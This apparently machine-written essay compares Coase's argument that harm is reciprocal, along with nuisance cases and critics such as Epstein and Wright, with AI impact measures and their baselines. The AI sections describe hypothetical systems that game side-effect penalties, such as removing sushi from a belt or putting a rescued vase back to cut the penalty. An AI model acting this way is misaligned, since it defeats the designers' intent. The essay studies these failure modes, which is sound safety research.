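# Coase on reciprocal harm, and the entitlements built into measures of AI side effects

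## Side effects, baselines and the question of who is entitled to what

A confectioner runs machinery whose noise and vibrations disturb a doctor working nearby. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, the economist Ronald Coase (1960) saw the usual description of this case, that the confectioner harms the doctor, as incomplete, because stopping the machinery to spare the doctor would harm the confectioner.

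AI safety researchers, who study how to prevent AI systems from causing accidents and other harms, have run into similar conflicts. While working on a task, an AI system often changes the world in ways the task did not require, and researchers call these changes side effects. One proposal for limiting them is an impact measure, a rule that scores how much the system has changed the world. Designers can subtract that score from the system's reward as an impact penalty, and some hoped that such a penalty could work without any knowledge of human values. Must an impact measure still presuppose a decision about who has a right to what? If so, how neutral can it be?

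### Interests and entitlements

The doctor and the confectioner both have an interest at stake. In *Harm and Self-Interest*, the philosopher Joel Feinberg explained interests through the literal meaning of "stake", the amount a gambler risks on a wager. On his account, people have an interest in the things they stand to gain or lose by. Two people's interests can conflict even when neither is mistaken about anything.

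An entitlement is a right, recognised by law or custom, to do something or to be free from something, and it settles who must give way in a conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) defines rights as entitlements to act or be in a certain state, or to have others do so. The doctor has an interest in quiet whatever the law is, but he is entitled to it only if law or custom requires the confectioner to give way.

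Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, treated setting entitlements as the first job of any legal system. When two people's interests conflict, the state has to favour one side, and if it declines to choose, the stronger or shrewder party wins. In their example, Taney likes noise and his neighbour Marshall likes silence. The law has to entitle Taney to make noise or Marshall to have quiet because "we must start somewhere", though whoever loses out can then try to buy the entitlement from the other. On this account, leaving matters alone is also a choice. When the law leaves the victim of a car accident to bear the loss, it gives the injurer an entitlement to be free of liability, and the state will step in if the victim's friends try to take compensation by force.

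Who starts with the entitlement matters even where bargaining costs nothing. If Marshall has to buy silence from Taney, he is poorer, and Taney richer, than under the opposite rule. Since what each will pay depends partly on his wealth, the amount of noise may differ too. Calabresi and Melamed also separated who holds an entitlement from how the law protects it. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price its holder accepts, while under a liability rule, anyone may override it by paying a sum the state sets. The law does not allow holders to sell some entitlements at all.

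### What a reward function leaves out

Designers of AI systems developed impact measures in response to a practical problem. In reinforcement learning, the designer writes a reward function, which gives each action a numerical reward, and the system learns which actions earn the most. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, imagined a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. Since the reward depends only on the box, the robot loses no reward by knocking the vase over, and it will probably do so if that is the quickest way across. Leaving the vase out of the reward function has the same effect as deciding that it is worthless, even though nobody made that decision.

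A designer can penalise a robot for breaking a vase, but that penalty does not cover the electrical socket it might short-circuit or the walls it might damage. Amodei and colleagues doubted that a designer could find and penalise every such disruption, so they looked for a general deterrent that might carry over from one task to the next. Knocking over furniture, for example, is probably bad whether the robot is painting or cleaning. They had reason to expect such a deterrent to be mostly helpful, because the existing state of the world may already reflect human preferences, which would make a disturbance more likely to spoil something than to improve it. That is plausible for a tidy office, but less so where people disagree about whether the existing state is good.

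Amodei and colleagues treated side effects as a stand-in for negative externalities, economists' term for costs an activity imposes on outsiders. They wrote that if everyone likes a side effect, there is no need to avoid it. Their vase has no stated owner, which keeps the example simple. If the person who wants the box moved also owns the vase, the only question is how much she would mind losing it. If a neighbour owns it, a quick delivery benefits one person and puts another's vase at risk, and the case starts to resemble that of the confectioner and the doctor.

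Some tasks cannot be done without destroying something. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, compares breaking a vase with breaking eggs. A system whose task is to get from A to B can walk round the vase and lose a little time, but a system whose task is to make an omelette has to break eggs. Both breakages are irreversible, so a strict constraint against irreversible acts would save the vase but rule out the omelette, however high the reward for making it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore preferred a penalty on impact, to be weighed against the reward.

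### The general form of an impact penalty

In the version of Krakovna and colleagues, the system receives at each time step *t* a total reward of

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

The first term, r, is the ordinary task reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ. The next state is sₜ₊₁, which the designer compares with a baseline state of the world, s′ₜ₊₁. The deviation measure, d, gives the distance between these two states, and β sets how much task reward is subtracted for each unit of deviation.

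Suppose that the short route through the vase earns 1 more point than the long way round, that making an omelette earns 50, and that breaking the vase and breaking the eggs each count as a deviation of 10. With β at 1, breaking the vase loses 10 points to gain 1, so the system does better to go round it, while the omelette still yields a net 40. The same happens for any β between 0.1 and 5. Below that range the system breaks the vase, and above it the system doesn't make the omelette. The deviation measure in this example treats the vase and the eggs alike, so the difference in behaviour comes entirely from the size of the task reward.

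Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had written the same idea as U = u − μR, where u is the system's goal, R is the penalty and μ is the scaling factor. As a precaution, they added that u should have an upper limit the system can approach fairly easily and R should have none, so that success at the task could never outweigh unlimited impact.

Designers can choose the deviation measure and the baseline separately. A deviation measure needs a description of the world, and the distance it gives depends on that description. Amodei and colleagues observed that a spinning fan can be represented as either a constant part of the room or a constantly changing one. More elaborate measures are based on the options that remain open, for instance how many states of the world the system could still reach.

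### Three baselines and the no-op

Two of the usual baselines require a no-op, an action that counts as doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues assume a no-op with the same effect as switching the system off for one time step. This is easy to picture for a robot on an empty floor, whose motors stay still, but harder for a robot carrying a heavy box. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that stopping suddenly in that case may not be passive at all. They suggested that designers could instead compare the system with a procedure already known to be safe, even if that procedure does the task less well.

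The starting-state baseline is the world as it stood when the system began work (s′ₜ = s₀). In a room where nothing else moves, the system is penalized for breaking the vase, as expected. Krakovna and colleagues devised a small simulated restaurant where other things do move. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, who eats it if it reaches the end. The dish was uneaten at the start, so the customer's meal counts as an irreversible change, and the system can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt.

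The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the system had done nothing since the start (s′ₜ = sₜ⁽⁰⁾, the state at time *t* after no-ops from time 0). The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the system is not penalized for the meal. Armstrong and Levinstein used a version in which the AI was never turned on. To give that event a definite probability, they imagined the start signal passing along a wire through an unstable gas that had a tiny chance of blocking it. They then compared the expected world given the signal with the expected world without it. Inaction baselines cause trouble when the task is to prevent something. Suppose a vase will break if it reaches the end of the belt, and the system is rewarded for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the system had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for as long as it survives. The system can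 collect its reward and then reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the system had done nothing in place of its latest action (s′ₜ = sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾), so the point of comparison moves forward with every step. The system is penalized for rescuing the vase only at the step when it does so. One step later, the vase is safe whether or not the system acts, so putting it back on the belt doesn't reduce the penalty. On its own, this baseline misses delayed effects. Just after a system places a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore extend both branches into the future with no-ops and compare them there, where the vase breaks only on the branch in which the system placed it on the belt.

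Researchers were still building on this work in 2026, when *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* extended a measure that penalises a system for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, define a baseline as the value attained if nobody deploys the agent, and count any result below it as detrimental. They keep the comparison with inaction but judge the outcome by the designer's own preferences, so they do not present their measure as value-neutral. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) models how to price the risk of actions such as a payment or a database write. In this model, an action has a side effect only if its effect on designated parts of the world differs from that of a null action. A contract designates those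 parts and may also identify the null action.

### Why a measure without human values was attractive

A designer could build human judgements into the deviation measure, for example by weighting vases heavily and dust lightly, but many researchers hoped to avoid this. According to *value laden*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, a category is value-laden "when it passes through human goals and desires", so that an agent could not reliably tell what belongs in it without a lot of complicated information about those goals and desires and how to apply them. Researchers who drew up requirements for impact measures adopted this definition and asked for the opposite, a value-agnostic measure (called value-neutral from here on).

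The entry gives the example of a cure for cancer that also raises a patient's level of thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5%, which probably matters little, or raises serotonin by 5%, which matters a lot because it alters the patient's emotional state. A system with an excellent model of human biology could predict both changes and still have no way of knowing which one people would call important. A penalty on all side effects would cover the change in serotonin without anyone having to mention it. Such a penalty might also be easier to specify than one on only the important effects, because nobody has to say which effects those are. Similarly, a library of every possible book contains less information than a library with one book, because nobody has to specify which book to include.

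Armstrong and Levinstein had a related motive. A designer who tries to make a powerful system safe by adding clauses to its goal starts by forbidding it to kill people, then forbids it to imprison them or reduce their happiness, and needs more clauses as the system's power grows. A low-impact system built to make paperclips would make a few more of them and otherwise leave the world much as it was, even if its goal contained none of those clauses. Another argument was that designers most want an impact penalty when they have failed to teach a system human values, and a penalty that depends on the same teaching would fail too.

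Proponents saw difficulties early. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledged that every act shifts some particles. Designers want to avoid only *important* impact. The entry *low impact* uses the example of a system whose task is to paint all cars pink. People will notice that their cars are pink, which is acceptable. If the paint consists of self-replicating nanomachines, they may keep replicating, which is not. Permitting the first consequence and penalising the second because only the first is acceptable would bring back the value-laden boundary that the measure was meant to avoid. The entry leaves open whether some more abstract distinction could separate the two.

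### Four positions

Coase held that harm between conflicting activities is reciprocal, so naming one party as the harm-doer presupposes a decision about rights. His opponents hold that harm has a direction, which one can often establish before asking what either activity is worth. The wider dispute over his article includes Brian Simpson's legal criticisms from 1996, which Campbell and Klaes (2016) revisit in *What Did Ronald Coase Know about the Law of Tort?* Some designers of impact measures maintain that a measure can identify the changes that matter for safety without drawing on human values. Others want designers to state openly whose entitlements a measure protects, so that the people disadvantaged by that choice can dispute it.

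## Coase's case that harm runs both ways

Coase opposed a view that Arthur Pigou set out in *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920. Pigou distinguished an investment's private net product, which goes to the investor, from its social net product, which also counts gains and losses to everyone else. He argued that industrialists care only about the private product, so self-interest doesn't put resources to their best use when the two differ. One of his examples was factory smoke. He wrote that smoke in large towns inflicts a "heavy uncharged loss on the community" (quoted in Knowledge Problem's *Anatomy of Market Failure I*).

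By 1960 most economists had concluded that when a factory's smoke harms its neighbours, the government should make the owner pay for the damage, tax him by the same amount, or keep factories out of residential districts. All three remedies treat the smoke as something the factory does to its neighbours. Coase thought this was the wrong way to frame the question, because sparing the neighbours harms the factory. He saw a choice between letting the factory harm the neighbours and letting the neighbours harm the factory.

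He also noticed that Pigou, oddly, listed factory smoke under services for which nobody pays, since an owner who spends money to prevent smoke does his neighbours an unpaid favour. That suggests paying the owner a bounty, whereas most later economists wanted to tax him. Coase thought that if economists had noticed both remedies, they would probably have recognised that the problem was reciprocal. Preventing smoke is a favour only if the owner is entitled to make it, because otherwise he owes his neighbours clean air.

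### The doctor's consulting room

The English Court of Appeal decided *Sturges v Bridgman*, the dispute between the confectioner and the doctor, in 1879. The confectioner had two mortars in Wigmore Street, one in use on the same spot for over 60 years and the other for over 26. The doctor moved into neighbouring premises in Wimpole Street, and for eight years the machinery did him no harm. Then he added a consulting room at the bottom of the garden, against the wall of the confectioner's kitchen. The noise and vibration kept him from listening to his patients' chests or doing any work that needed thought. He asked for an injunction, a court order to stop the machinery, and the judges granted it.

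The confectioner's long use of the mortars did not help him. English law sometimes presumes that people have a right if they have exercised it for many years, but the judges held that there had been no nuisance until the doctor built his consulting room. About thirty years earlier, an invalid lady in the doctor's house had asked the confectioner not to start before eight in the morning, but the judges thought her complaint too trifling to count. The confectioner had to stop even though, on the judges' reasoning, the doctor's own building work had turned a harmless noise into a nuisance.

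The judges considered the objection that, if the doctor won, a man could build a house among the tanneries of Bermondsey, then an industrial part of London, and demand that they close. They answered that he would probably lose, because what would be a nuisance in fashionable Belgrave Square would not necessarily be one in Bermondsey. They also thought that refusing the doctor his injunction would discourage people from building houses.

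Coase doubted that the judges had settled how anyone would use the land. Suppose, for illustration, that running the mortars is worth £100 a year to the confectioner and costs the doctor £60. With the injunction, the doctor would accept any sum above £60 to let the machinery run, and the confectioner would pay up to £100. If the confectioner had won instead, the doctor would have offered at most £60 for quiet, and the confectioner would have refused, so the mortars run in both cases. If the figures were reversed, the mortars would stop in both. Provided that the two men can bargain at no cost, the judgment decides only who pays.

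### The wall and the chimney

*Bryant v Lefever*, decided in the same year as *Sturges*, is a stronger case for Coase because the smoke came from the victim's own fires, whereas the noise that disturbed the doctor in *Sturges* came from his neighbour's kitchen. In *Bryant*, two adjoining houses of about the same height had stood unchanged for thirty or forty years, and the plaintiff could light a fire in any room without trouble. In 1876 his neighbours rebuilt their house, raised a wall beside his chimneys and stacked timber on the roof. This blocked the flow of air, and his chimneys then smoked whenever he lit a fire.

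A jury awarded the plaintiff £40, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision. Lord Justice Bramwell found no evidence that the neighbours had caused a nuisance. Their house and timber were "harmless enough", he wrote, and the plaintiff had caused the nuisance himself by lighting a coal fire with his chimney so close to their wall. The plaintiff could end it by no longer lighting fires, moving the chimney or building it higher. Bramwell thought that if the wall had been there first, the plaintiff would obviously have been the cause, and that the order of events made no real difference. He added, as "in truth the same answer", that if the neighbours did cause the nuisance, they had a right to.

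His colleague Lord Justice Cotton accepted that the wall had seriously interfered with the plaintiff's comfort. Ordinarily that would make the neighbours liable, but they had only blocked the way out for smoke he had made himself, and he had no legal right to that way out. Cotton compared him to a man who drains filth onto his neighbour's land until the neighbour stops the drain. isurv's case summary, *Bryant v Lefever*, gives the underlying rule that nobody can dictate how a neighbour builds for the sake of "the general current of air common to all mankind".

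Coase argued that both men caused the smoke nuisance. Without the wall, the smoke would have gone up the chimney, and without the fires, there would have been no smoke. The judges could call the man who lit the fires the sole cause only by treating the wall as "the given factor", which they did by deciding that his neighbours had a legal right to build it. Bramwell stated his finding about causation before his finding about rights, but on Coase's account the first depended on the second. In the terms used for impact measures, Bramwell put the wall in the baseline and counted the smoke as the plaintiff's deviation from it. The jury, in effect, took the house with working chimneys as the baseline and counted the wall as the deviation.

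Coase considered a variation in which the smoke spoiled the timber. He had little doubt that the courts would then have held the man who lit the fires liable, even though his fires did no damage until his neighbours raised their wall.

In *Bass v Gregory* (1890), the courts protected a current of air. A public house called the Jolly Anglers had a brewing cellar ventilated by a shaft that led into an old well in a neighbour's yard. The neighbour blocked the well, perhaps because he disliked the smell, and the judge ordered him to unblock it. The air moved through a "strictly defined channel" and had done so for over forty years, long enough for the law to presume a right. Coase remarked that an economist might be tempted to add "but the air moved all the same". The plaintiffs in both cases had lost a flow of air because of something a neighbour did on his own property, and the outcomes differed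 because the law recognised a right to that air in only one of them.

### Cattle, crops and the size of the herd

To show what bargaining could do, Coase imagined a rancher and a farmer on neighbouring land, with no fence to keep the cattle out of the crops. Crops sell at $1 a ton, and fencing the farm would cost $9 a year. The second and third columns of the table give Coase's figures for the damage. The last two columns give the most the farmer would pay each year to reduce the herd to the size shown, depending on how many steers he thinks the rancher would otherwise keep.

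| Steers in the herd | Crop loss per year | Loss added by the last steer | Farmer's highest offer if he expects 3 steers | Farmer's highest offer if he expects 4 steers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | – | $6 | $9 |
| 1 | $1 | $1 | $5 | $8 |
| 2 | $3 | $2 | $3 | $6 |
| 3 | $6 | $3 | $0 | $3 |
| 4 | $10 | $4 | – | $0 |

If the rancher is liable for the damage, adding a third steer costs him another $3 a year in compensation. If he is not liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 a year to do without that steer, so he gives up $3 by keeping it. Under either rule, he keeps the steer if it would earn him $4 a year before counting the $3, and does without it if it would earn him only $2. Coase concluded that the size of the herd does not depend on whether the rancher is liable, because giving up a payment is equivalent to making one of the same amount.

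Without liability, though, the farmer's offer depends on how many steers the rancher would keep if nobody paid him. Coase assumed three, admitted that the choice was arbitrary, and reworked the example with four. Four steers would destroy $10 of crops, but the farmer could put up a fence for $9, so he would never pay more than $9 to prevent the damage. He would now offer up to $6 for a reduction to two steers, up from $3 when the herd started at three. In both cases, the rancher gives up $3 by keeping three steers instead of two. If the third steer earns him only $2, he therefore settles on the same herd from either starting point.

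The starting herd affects how much money the farmer can lose. If the rancher keeps two steers and is liable, the farmer receives $3 for his lost crops and is no worse off than if there were no cattle. If the rancher isn't liable, the farmer bears the $3 loss himself and may also have paid the rancher up to $3 to reduce the herd to two, or up to $6 if he expected four steers. He could be as much as $9 a year worse off, and part of that sum depends only on what he believed the rancher would otherwise do.

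A rancher who is not liable for crop damage would gain by threatening to keep more cattle than he wants, because the farmer would pay him to keep fewer. Coase accepted that he might do this, and that a farmer protected by liability might plant land he hoped the rancher would pay him to abandon. He dismissed such manoeuvres as "preliminaries to an agreement" which would not affect the long-run result. That is reasonable if bargaining costs nothing, but bluffing and detecting bluffs are part of what makes bargaining expensive.

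Sometimes it is better for the farmer to give way even though the rancher is liable for the damage. In another of Coase's examples, a tract of land yields crops worth $12 at a cost of $10, a profit of $2, and the cattle destroy $3 of the crop. The rancher would gain by paying anything less than $3 to have the tract left unplanted, and the farmer would accept anything over $2, so a payment between the two leaves both better off.

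The cattle example also avoids the complication, raised by Calabresi and Melamed, that what people will pay depends partly on their wealth. The rancher and the farmer are businesses, and a ton of crops, unlike the doctor's peace and quiet, has a market price, which is what it is worth to either of them however rich he is.

### When bargaining is expensive

George Stigler named this result the Coase theorem in 1966. In its usual form, the theorem holds that if rights are well defined and bargaining costs nothing, resources end up in the same use whoever holds the rights at the start. Frischmann and Marciano (2014), in *Understanding The Problem of Social Cost*, traced how early readers reduced Coase's article to this one result. The sections that lead up to it and prove it fill about seven and a half of the article's 44 pages, and economists took much less interest in the rest. Frischmann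 and Marciano found the same narrowing in a 1963 survey by Ralph Turvey, one of Coase's former students, who went back to describing one party as imposing a cost and the other as suffering it.

Coase called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption". People have to find out whom to deal with, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. If this costs more than they would gain by rearranging their rights, they leave the rights as they are, so a court that grants an injunction may decide how people use the land. When smoke affects a large number of people, Coase thought government regulation might work better than bargaining. He also thought doing nothing might be better than regulation, because regulation has its own costs.

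Coase tested Pigou's approach on one of Pigou's own examples, in which sparks from railway engines burn the surrounding woods and the railway pays the owners nothing. Pigou gave the example while discussing how the state might improve on "natural" tendencies. Coase looked up the law and found that a railway running steam engines without express permission from Parliament was liable for the fires they started, even if it had not been negligent. Railways usually escaped liability because Parliament had given them that permission. Pigou had mistaken an entitlement granted by statute for the natural situation.

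Coase then asked whether it would be better to make the railway pay when bargaining with everyone along the line is too expensive. In his example, a railway that does not have to pay runs two trains a day, and these are the effects in a year:

- The trains provide services worth $250 and use resources that would have produced $100 elsewhere.
- Their sparks destroy crops worth $120.
- Farmers stop planting the land most at risk, which loses crops worth $160 but frees resources that produce $150 elsewhere.

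With two trains, the railway adds $20 to the total value of production. If it has to pay for burnt crops, farmers no longer mind whether a crop burns or reaches the market, so they plant the risky land again and the damage doubles. A single train now burns $120 of crops, costs $50 to run and earns $150. The railway would lose $20 a year by running it, so it shuts down, and the $20 it added to production is lost.

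Coase chose these numbers to produce this result and acknowledged that, with other numbers, it would be better to make the railway pay, so the example is not an argument against liability in general. It shows that whoever decides the rule has to consider how the farmers will respond, as well as the railway. For a similar reason, Coase objected to taxing only the factory for its smoke.

### Three claims to keep apart

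Coase's article makes three claims, about causes, blame and who should hold rights, and a reader can accept one without accepting the others.

Coase's claim about causes is that both parties are but-for causes of the damage, meaning that it would not have happened if either had been absent. This is hard to dispute in any of his cases, but it doesn't establish very much. A pedestrian is a but-for cause of being run over, since she would not have been hit if she had stayed at home, but hardly anyone would say that she and the driver had therefore harmed each other.

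If both activities cause the harm, causation alone cannot identify one person as the harm-doer, so blame must rest on something else. In *Bryant v Lefever* that was the right to build the wall, and Coase generalised from cases like this to the view that naming a harm-doer presupposes a decision about rights. Miceli (2024), in *Reciprocal Causation*, describes the idea behind the Coase theorem as the absence of a definite direction for the "arrow of causation". Coase's conclusion follows only if nothing else about a case can supply the direction, such as who arrived first, who acted and who merely stayed put, or whose smoke crossed the boundary. Critics of reciprocity think such facts can supply it, and this is their main disagreement with Coase.

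Coase also claimed that rights should go wherever they make production most valuable. Almost immediately after asking whether A should be allowed to harm B or B to harm A, he wrote that the problem is "to avoid the more serious harm". He later described the economic problem in all such cases as maximising the value of production, and thought the legal presumption that decided *Bass v Gregory* was about as relevant to that problem as the colour of the judge's eyes.

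This is a value judgment, and it does not follow from the claims about causes and blame. If the mortars are worth £100 to the confectioner, quiet is worth £60 to the doctor, and the two cannot bargain, then maximising the value of production gives the right to the confectioner. So does a rule that favours whoever was there first. A rule that puts the care of patients ahead of confectionery gives it to the doctor, and a rule that favours the poorer man can't be applied without knowing which of them is poorer. A supporter of any of these rules can agree that both men caused the disturbance and that neither is the harm-doer until somebody assigns the right. Someone could also reject reciprocity, hold that the confectioner plainly harms the doctor, and still let him carry on because his work is worth more.

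Coase was open about the judgment involved in comparing social arrangements by the value of production. He wrote that if bargaining were costless, only the clarity of rights and the predictability of legal decisions would matter, "questions of equity apart". He measured production at market value because economists usually did, but said that people choosing between social arrangements should consider the effects in all spheres of life. He also cited the economist Frank Knight's view that problems of welfare economics must ultimately dissolve into "a study of aesthetics and morals". These qualifications take up a few lines of a long article, which may be why so many readers took the value of production to be its only standard.

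### Hale on coercion and property

The American legal scholar Robert Hale had made a related argument about coercion 37 years earlier. *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (Hale, 1923) reviewed a book by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who wanted the government to stop private people from compelling one another and otherwise leave most economic life alone. Carver described protecting property as preventing force against the owner. Hale replied that it goes much further, because the law forbids everyone else to touch the owner's things, even peacefully.

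Hale's first example was a customer who pays five cents for a bag of peanuts. The law forbids him to eat them without the owner's permission, and the five cents buys that permission. The same reasoning has more serious consequences for a man with no money. No law forbids him to eat, but all the food he could eat belongs to somebody, and the law forbids him to take it. No law forbids him to grow food either, but in a settled country every plot of land he might use also has an owner. Unless an owner makes an exception, the law of property leaves him to work on some employer's terms or starve. Hale thought the pressure ran the other way as well, since workers can withhold their labour and customers their money. Each person's income then depends on how much pressure he can put on others and how much he can resist.

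Hale insisted that calling an act coercive does not condemn it. He thought the usual definition, which counts pressure as coercion only when it violates a legal duty, was circular, because it makes every legal system forbid private coercion by definition, whatever the system lets people do to one another. Coase's objection to the ordinary idea of harm has the same structure. If the confectioner counts as harming the doctor only because the doctor has a right to quiet, then the harm cannot also be the reason for giving the doctor that right.

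Hale concluded that transferring control of a factory from its owner to public officials or a union would change who exercises the constraint that the government helps to enforce, but not the amount of constraint. This makes his concept of coercion a poor tool for deciding which system of property is better. According to *Are Markets Coercive?*, a recent blog post, progressive legal scholars and conservative critics of liberalism both quote Hale to indict capitalism, and both are mistaken. Hale's definition gives them little support, because the system that replaced capitalism would also involve coercion.

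Hale also objected to treating market value as a measure of what a community needs. Carver had compared spending to voting with dollars. Hale replied that the rich have more of these votes, so a rich man's minor need can have more influence on what industry produces than a poor man's urgent one. The objection applies equally to Coase's standard, the market value of production. Prices depend partly on who has money to spend, which depends partly on the rights people already hold, so a rule that assigns new rights by market value partly reflects the old ones.

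Toward the end of his article, Coase also described property as a set of legal permissions. A landowner, he wrote, has the right to carry out a limited list of actions on the land, which may include making smoke or noise. The cost of exercising any such right is the loss that other people suffer. He complained that economists compared an ideal world with a state of laissez-faire without saying what laws laissez-faire included. He thought they would do better to start from something close to the existing situation and ask whether a proposed change would improve it. This starting point is definite, but it already includes the railway's permission to scatter sparks and the neighbour's right to build his wall.

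## The case that harm has a direction

Coase's critics can accept that the doctor's trouble required both a noisy kitchen and a consulting room next to it, but they deny that this puts the two men in the same position. The noise travelled from the kitchen to the consulting room, and nothing travelled back. On their view, a fact like this can show who did the harm before anyone asks what confectionery or medicine is worth.

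### Epstein's four causal patterns

The American legal scholar Richard Epstein tried to build a theory of tort, the law of civil wrongs, on facts of this kind. In *A Theory of Strict Liability* (1973), he argued that "A hit B" does not mean "B hit A", even though B had to be there for A to hit him. The but-for test of causation misses this difference, because the injury would not have happened if either person had been absent.

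Kelley (1978), in *Causation and Justice*, set out why Epstein wanted to start from causation. Moral blame could not be the basis of tort, because courts also hold insane people liable, and nobody blames them. Economic efficiency could not be the basis either, since judges have no scales for weighing the costs and benefits involved. Neither standard settles who should bear a loss when both parties behaved reasonably. Epstein proposed that causing someone harm is enough to make a person liable unless he can offer a good reason to the contrary. He recognised four ways of causing harm:

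- **Force:** A hit B.
- **Fright:** A frightened B.
- **Compulsion:** A compelled B to hit C.
- **Dangerous conditions:** A created a dangerous condition that resulted in harm to B, through force, fright or compulsion.

The confectioner's case fits the first pattern fairly well, since his mortars shook the doctor's room. To illustrate the fourth, Epstein imagined someone leaving a vase near the edge of a high shelf, above a man's seat. If it falls on the man, whoever left it there has harmed him. Epstein held that if a third person picks it up and throws it at the man, only the thrower has harmed him, because he could have done the same with a vase left safely in the middle of the shelf.

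Epstein rejected the but-for test because it concerns what would have happened if things had been different, whereas causation, he argued, concerns what did happen. For the same reason, he denied that omissions can be causes. If he was right, it should be possible to identify harm without comparing the actual course of events to a baseline. That would be an advantage over impact measures, which always compare the actual world with some alternative.

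Kelley argued that Epstein could not avoid comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened. If A hits B on the nose and it bleeds, an onlooker sees a blow and then blood. To say that the blow caused the bleeding is to claim a relationship between the two, and if that means the nose would not otherwise have bled, the claim relies on the but-for test. "A hit B" mentions no injury, so it does not by itself claim that A harmed B. Epstein's own argument about the thrown vase depends on what would have happened if the vase had been somewhere safer. People also describe omissions as causes, as when they say that flowers died because the gardener failed to water them.

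These objections do not change the fact that A hit B and not the reverse. But they do show that calling the blow harmful requires some idea of how B would have fared without it. Epstein kept his theory. In *Toward a General Theory of Tort Law*, he returned to his early work and defended a rigorous conception of causation under strict liability, which makes people answer for harm even when they were not at fault.

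H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré, whose *Causation in the Law* (1959) inspired Epstein, had accepted the comparison and tried to define its starting point. They saw a cause as something that interferes with the normal course of events. Kelley objected that "normal" changes meaning during their argument. In a physical system, it means what follows from physical laws, but in human affairs, it means what people usually do. Someone who boils water for tea every morning is acting normally, yet she causes the water to boil. Hart and Honoré need the second meaning to explain why only the omission of a normal precaution counts as a cause. Kelley thought they were really judging moral responsibility there. A designer who uses "what would normally happen" as a baseline has to choose between the same two meanings.

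### A cause and the responsible cause

One can accept everything Coase said about causes and still hold that harm has a direction. Wright (1987), in *The Efficiency Theory of Causation and Responsibility*, distinguished being *a* cause of an injury from being *the* responsible cause. The economist Robert Cooter had called it absurd to say that the missing horseshoe nail in the nursery rhyme caused the kingdom's downfall. Wright replied that this is absurd only if one is looking for the responsible cause, since the missing nail was plainly one cause among many.

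Wright identified causes with the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition is a cause if it belonged to a set of actual conditions that together were enough to produce the result, but would not have been enough without it. Suppose two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Neither is a but-for cause, but each passes the NESS test. If one fire destroys the house before the other arrives, only the first is a cause.

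The confectioner and the doctor both pass this test. On Wright's account, though, a court deciding who is liable has to answer three questions, only one of which is about causation:

1. Did the defendant behave wrongfully, for example by being negligent or creating an extreme hazard?
2. Did the wrongful part of the defendant's behaviour contribute to the injury?
3. Does any principle excuse the defendant all the same?

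He illustrated the second question with *Weeks v McNulty*, an American case from 1898. A hotel owner had failed to install the fire escapes that the law required, and a guest died in a fire. The owner had done wrong, but he was not liable because the evidence showed that the guest would not have tried to use a fire escape. The doctor in *Sturges*, by contrast, contributed to the conflict by building his consulting room but did nothing wrong in building it.

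Wright accused Epstein of making the same mistake as the economists, which was to conflate causation with responsibility. Wright's solution is safer than Epstein's because it doesn't need causation to point in one direction. But it needs a standard of wrongful conduct, and in a dispute between neighbours that standard has to include a view of what each may do on his own land. Wright is therefore closer to Coase than he sounds. Both think that nobody can name the harm-doer without a view about rights, but Wright denies that economics can supply one.

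### Simpson's criticism and Coase's reply

Brian Simpson, an English legal historian, argued in 1996 that Coase had misread the report of *Sturges v Bridgman*. Campbell and Klaes agree with him about the law. Sir George Jessel, the judge who first heard the case, said that there was "really no dispute as to this being a nuisance". The serious question, then and on appeal, was whether the confectioner had acquired a right to make the noise by making it for so long. On Simpson's reading, the judges did not regard the two activities as competing uses of equal standing, and did not try to find out what either was worth.

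In his reply, Coase stressed that economists and lawyers have different professional skills, and declined to defend the passages Simpson had attacked. Simpson restated his criticisms forcefully, and later complained that nobody had seriously answered them. Campbell and Klaes think Simpson won the argument about legal history but understood so little of Coase's theory that he mostly criticised views Coase also rejected.

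Simpson's evidence shows that the judges thought the noise had a direction, but not that they found this direction without relying on an entitlement. They could call the noise a nuisance so quickly because they assumed that an occupier was entitled to quiet on his own premises, which left only the question of whether the confectioner had acquired a competing right. A case argued entirely in terms of rights is about what Coase's theory would predict. Simpson also went slightly too far in saying that the judges ignored the conflict between two uses of land, since the appeal judges worried about discouraging people from building houses.

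### The invasion test

If rights determine which conduct is wrongful, anyone who argues that harm has a direction needs an account of rights that does not come from weighing costs. In *Jefferson Meets Coase*, Claeys (2007) found one in the theory of natural rights that informed American law from the founding until about 1920. On this theory, people have rights under general principles of natural law, and the main purpose of human law is to secure them.

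Claeys's first piece of evidence was the law of trespass. If a rancher's cattle wander across a farmer's empty field and damage nothing, the rancher has still committed a trespass, because crossing the boundary is itself the harm. This rule is hard to explain as a way to minimise the total cost of accidents, since the cattle cost the farmer nothing, but easy to explain if owners have a right to decide who enters their land.

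This suggests a general test, under which a person harms a neighbour by sending something across the neighbour's boundary. The table applies this invasion test to *Fontainebleau* (1959) and *Cooke v Forbes* (1867–68), and to three of the cases Coase discussed at length.

| Case | What crossed the boundary | Harm-doer under the invasion test | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sturges v Bridgman* | Noise and vibration | The confectioner | The confectioner had to stop |
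| *Bryant v Lefever* | Nothing | Nobody | The neighbours were not liable for their wall |
| *Fontainebleau* | Nothing | Nobody | The hotel could build its tower |
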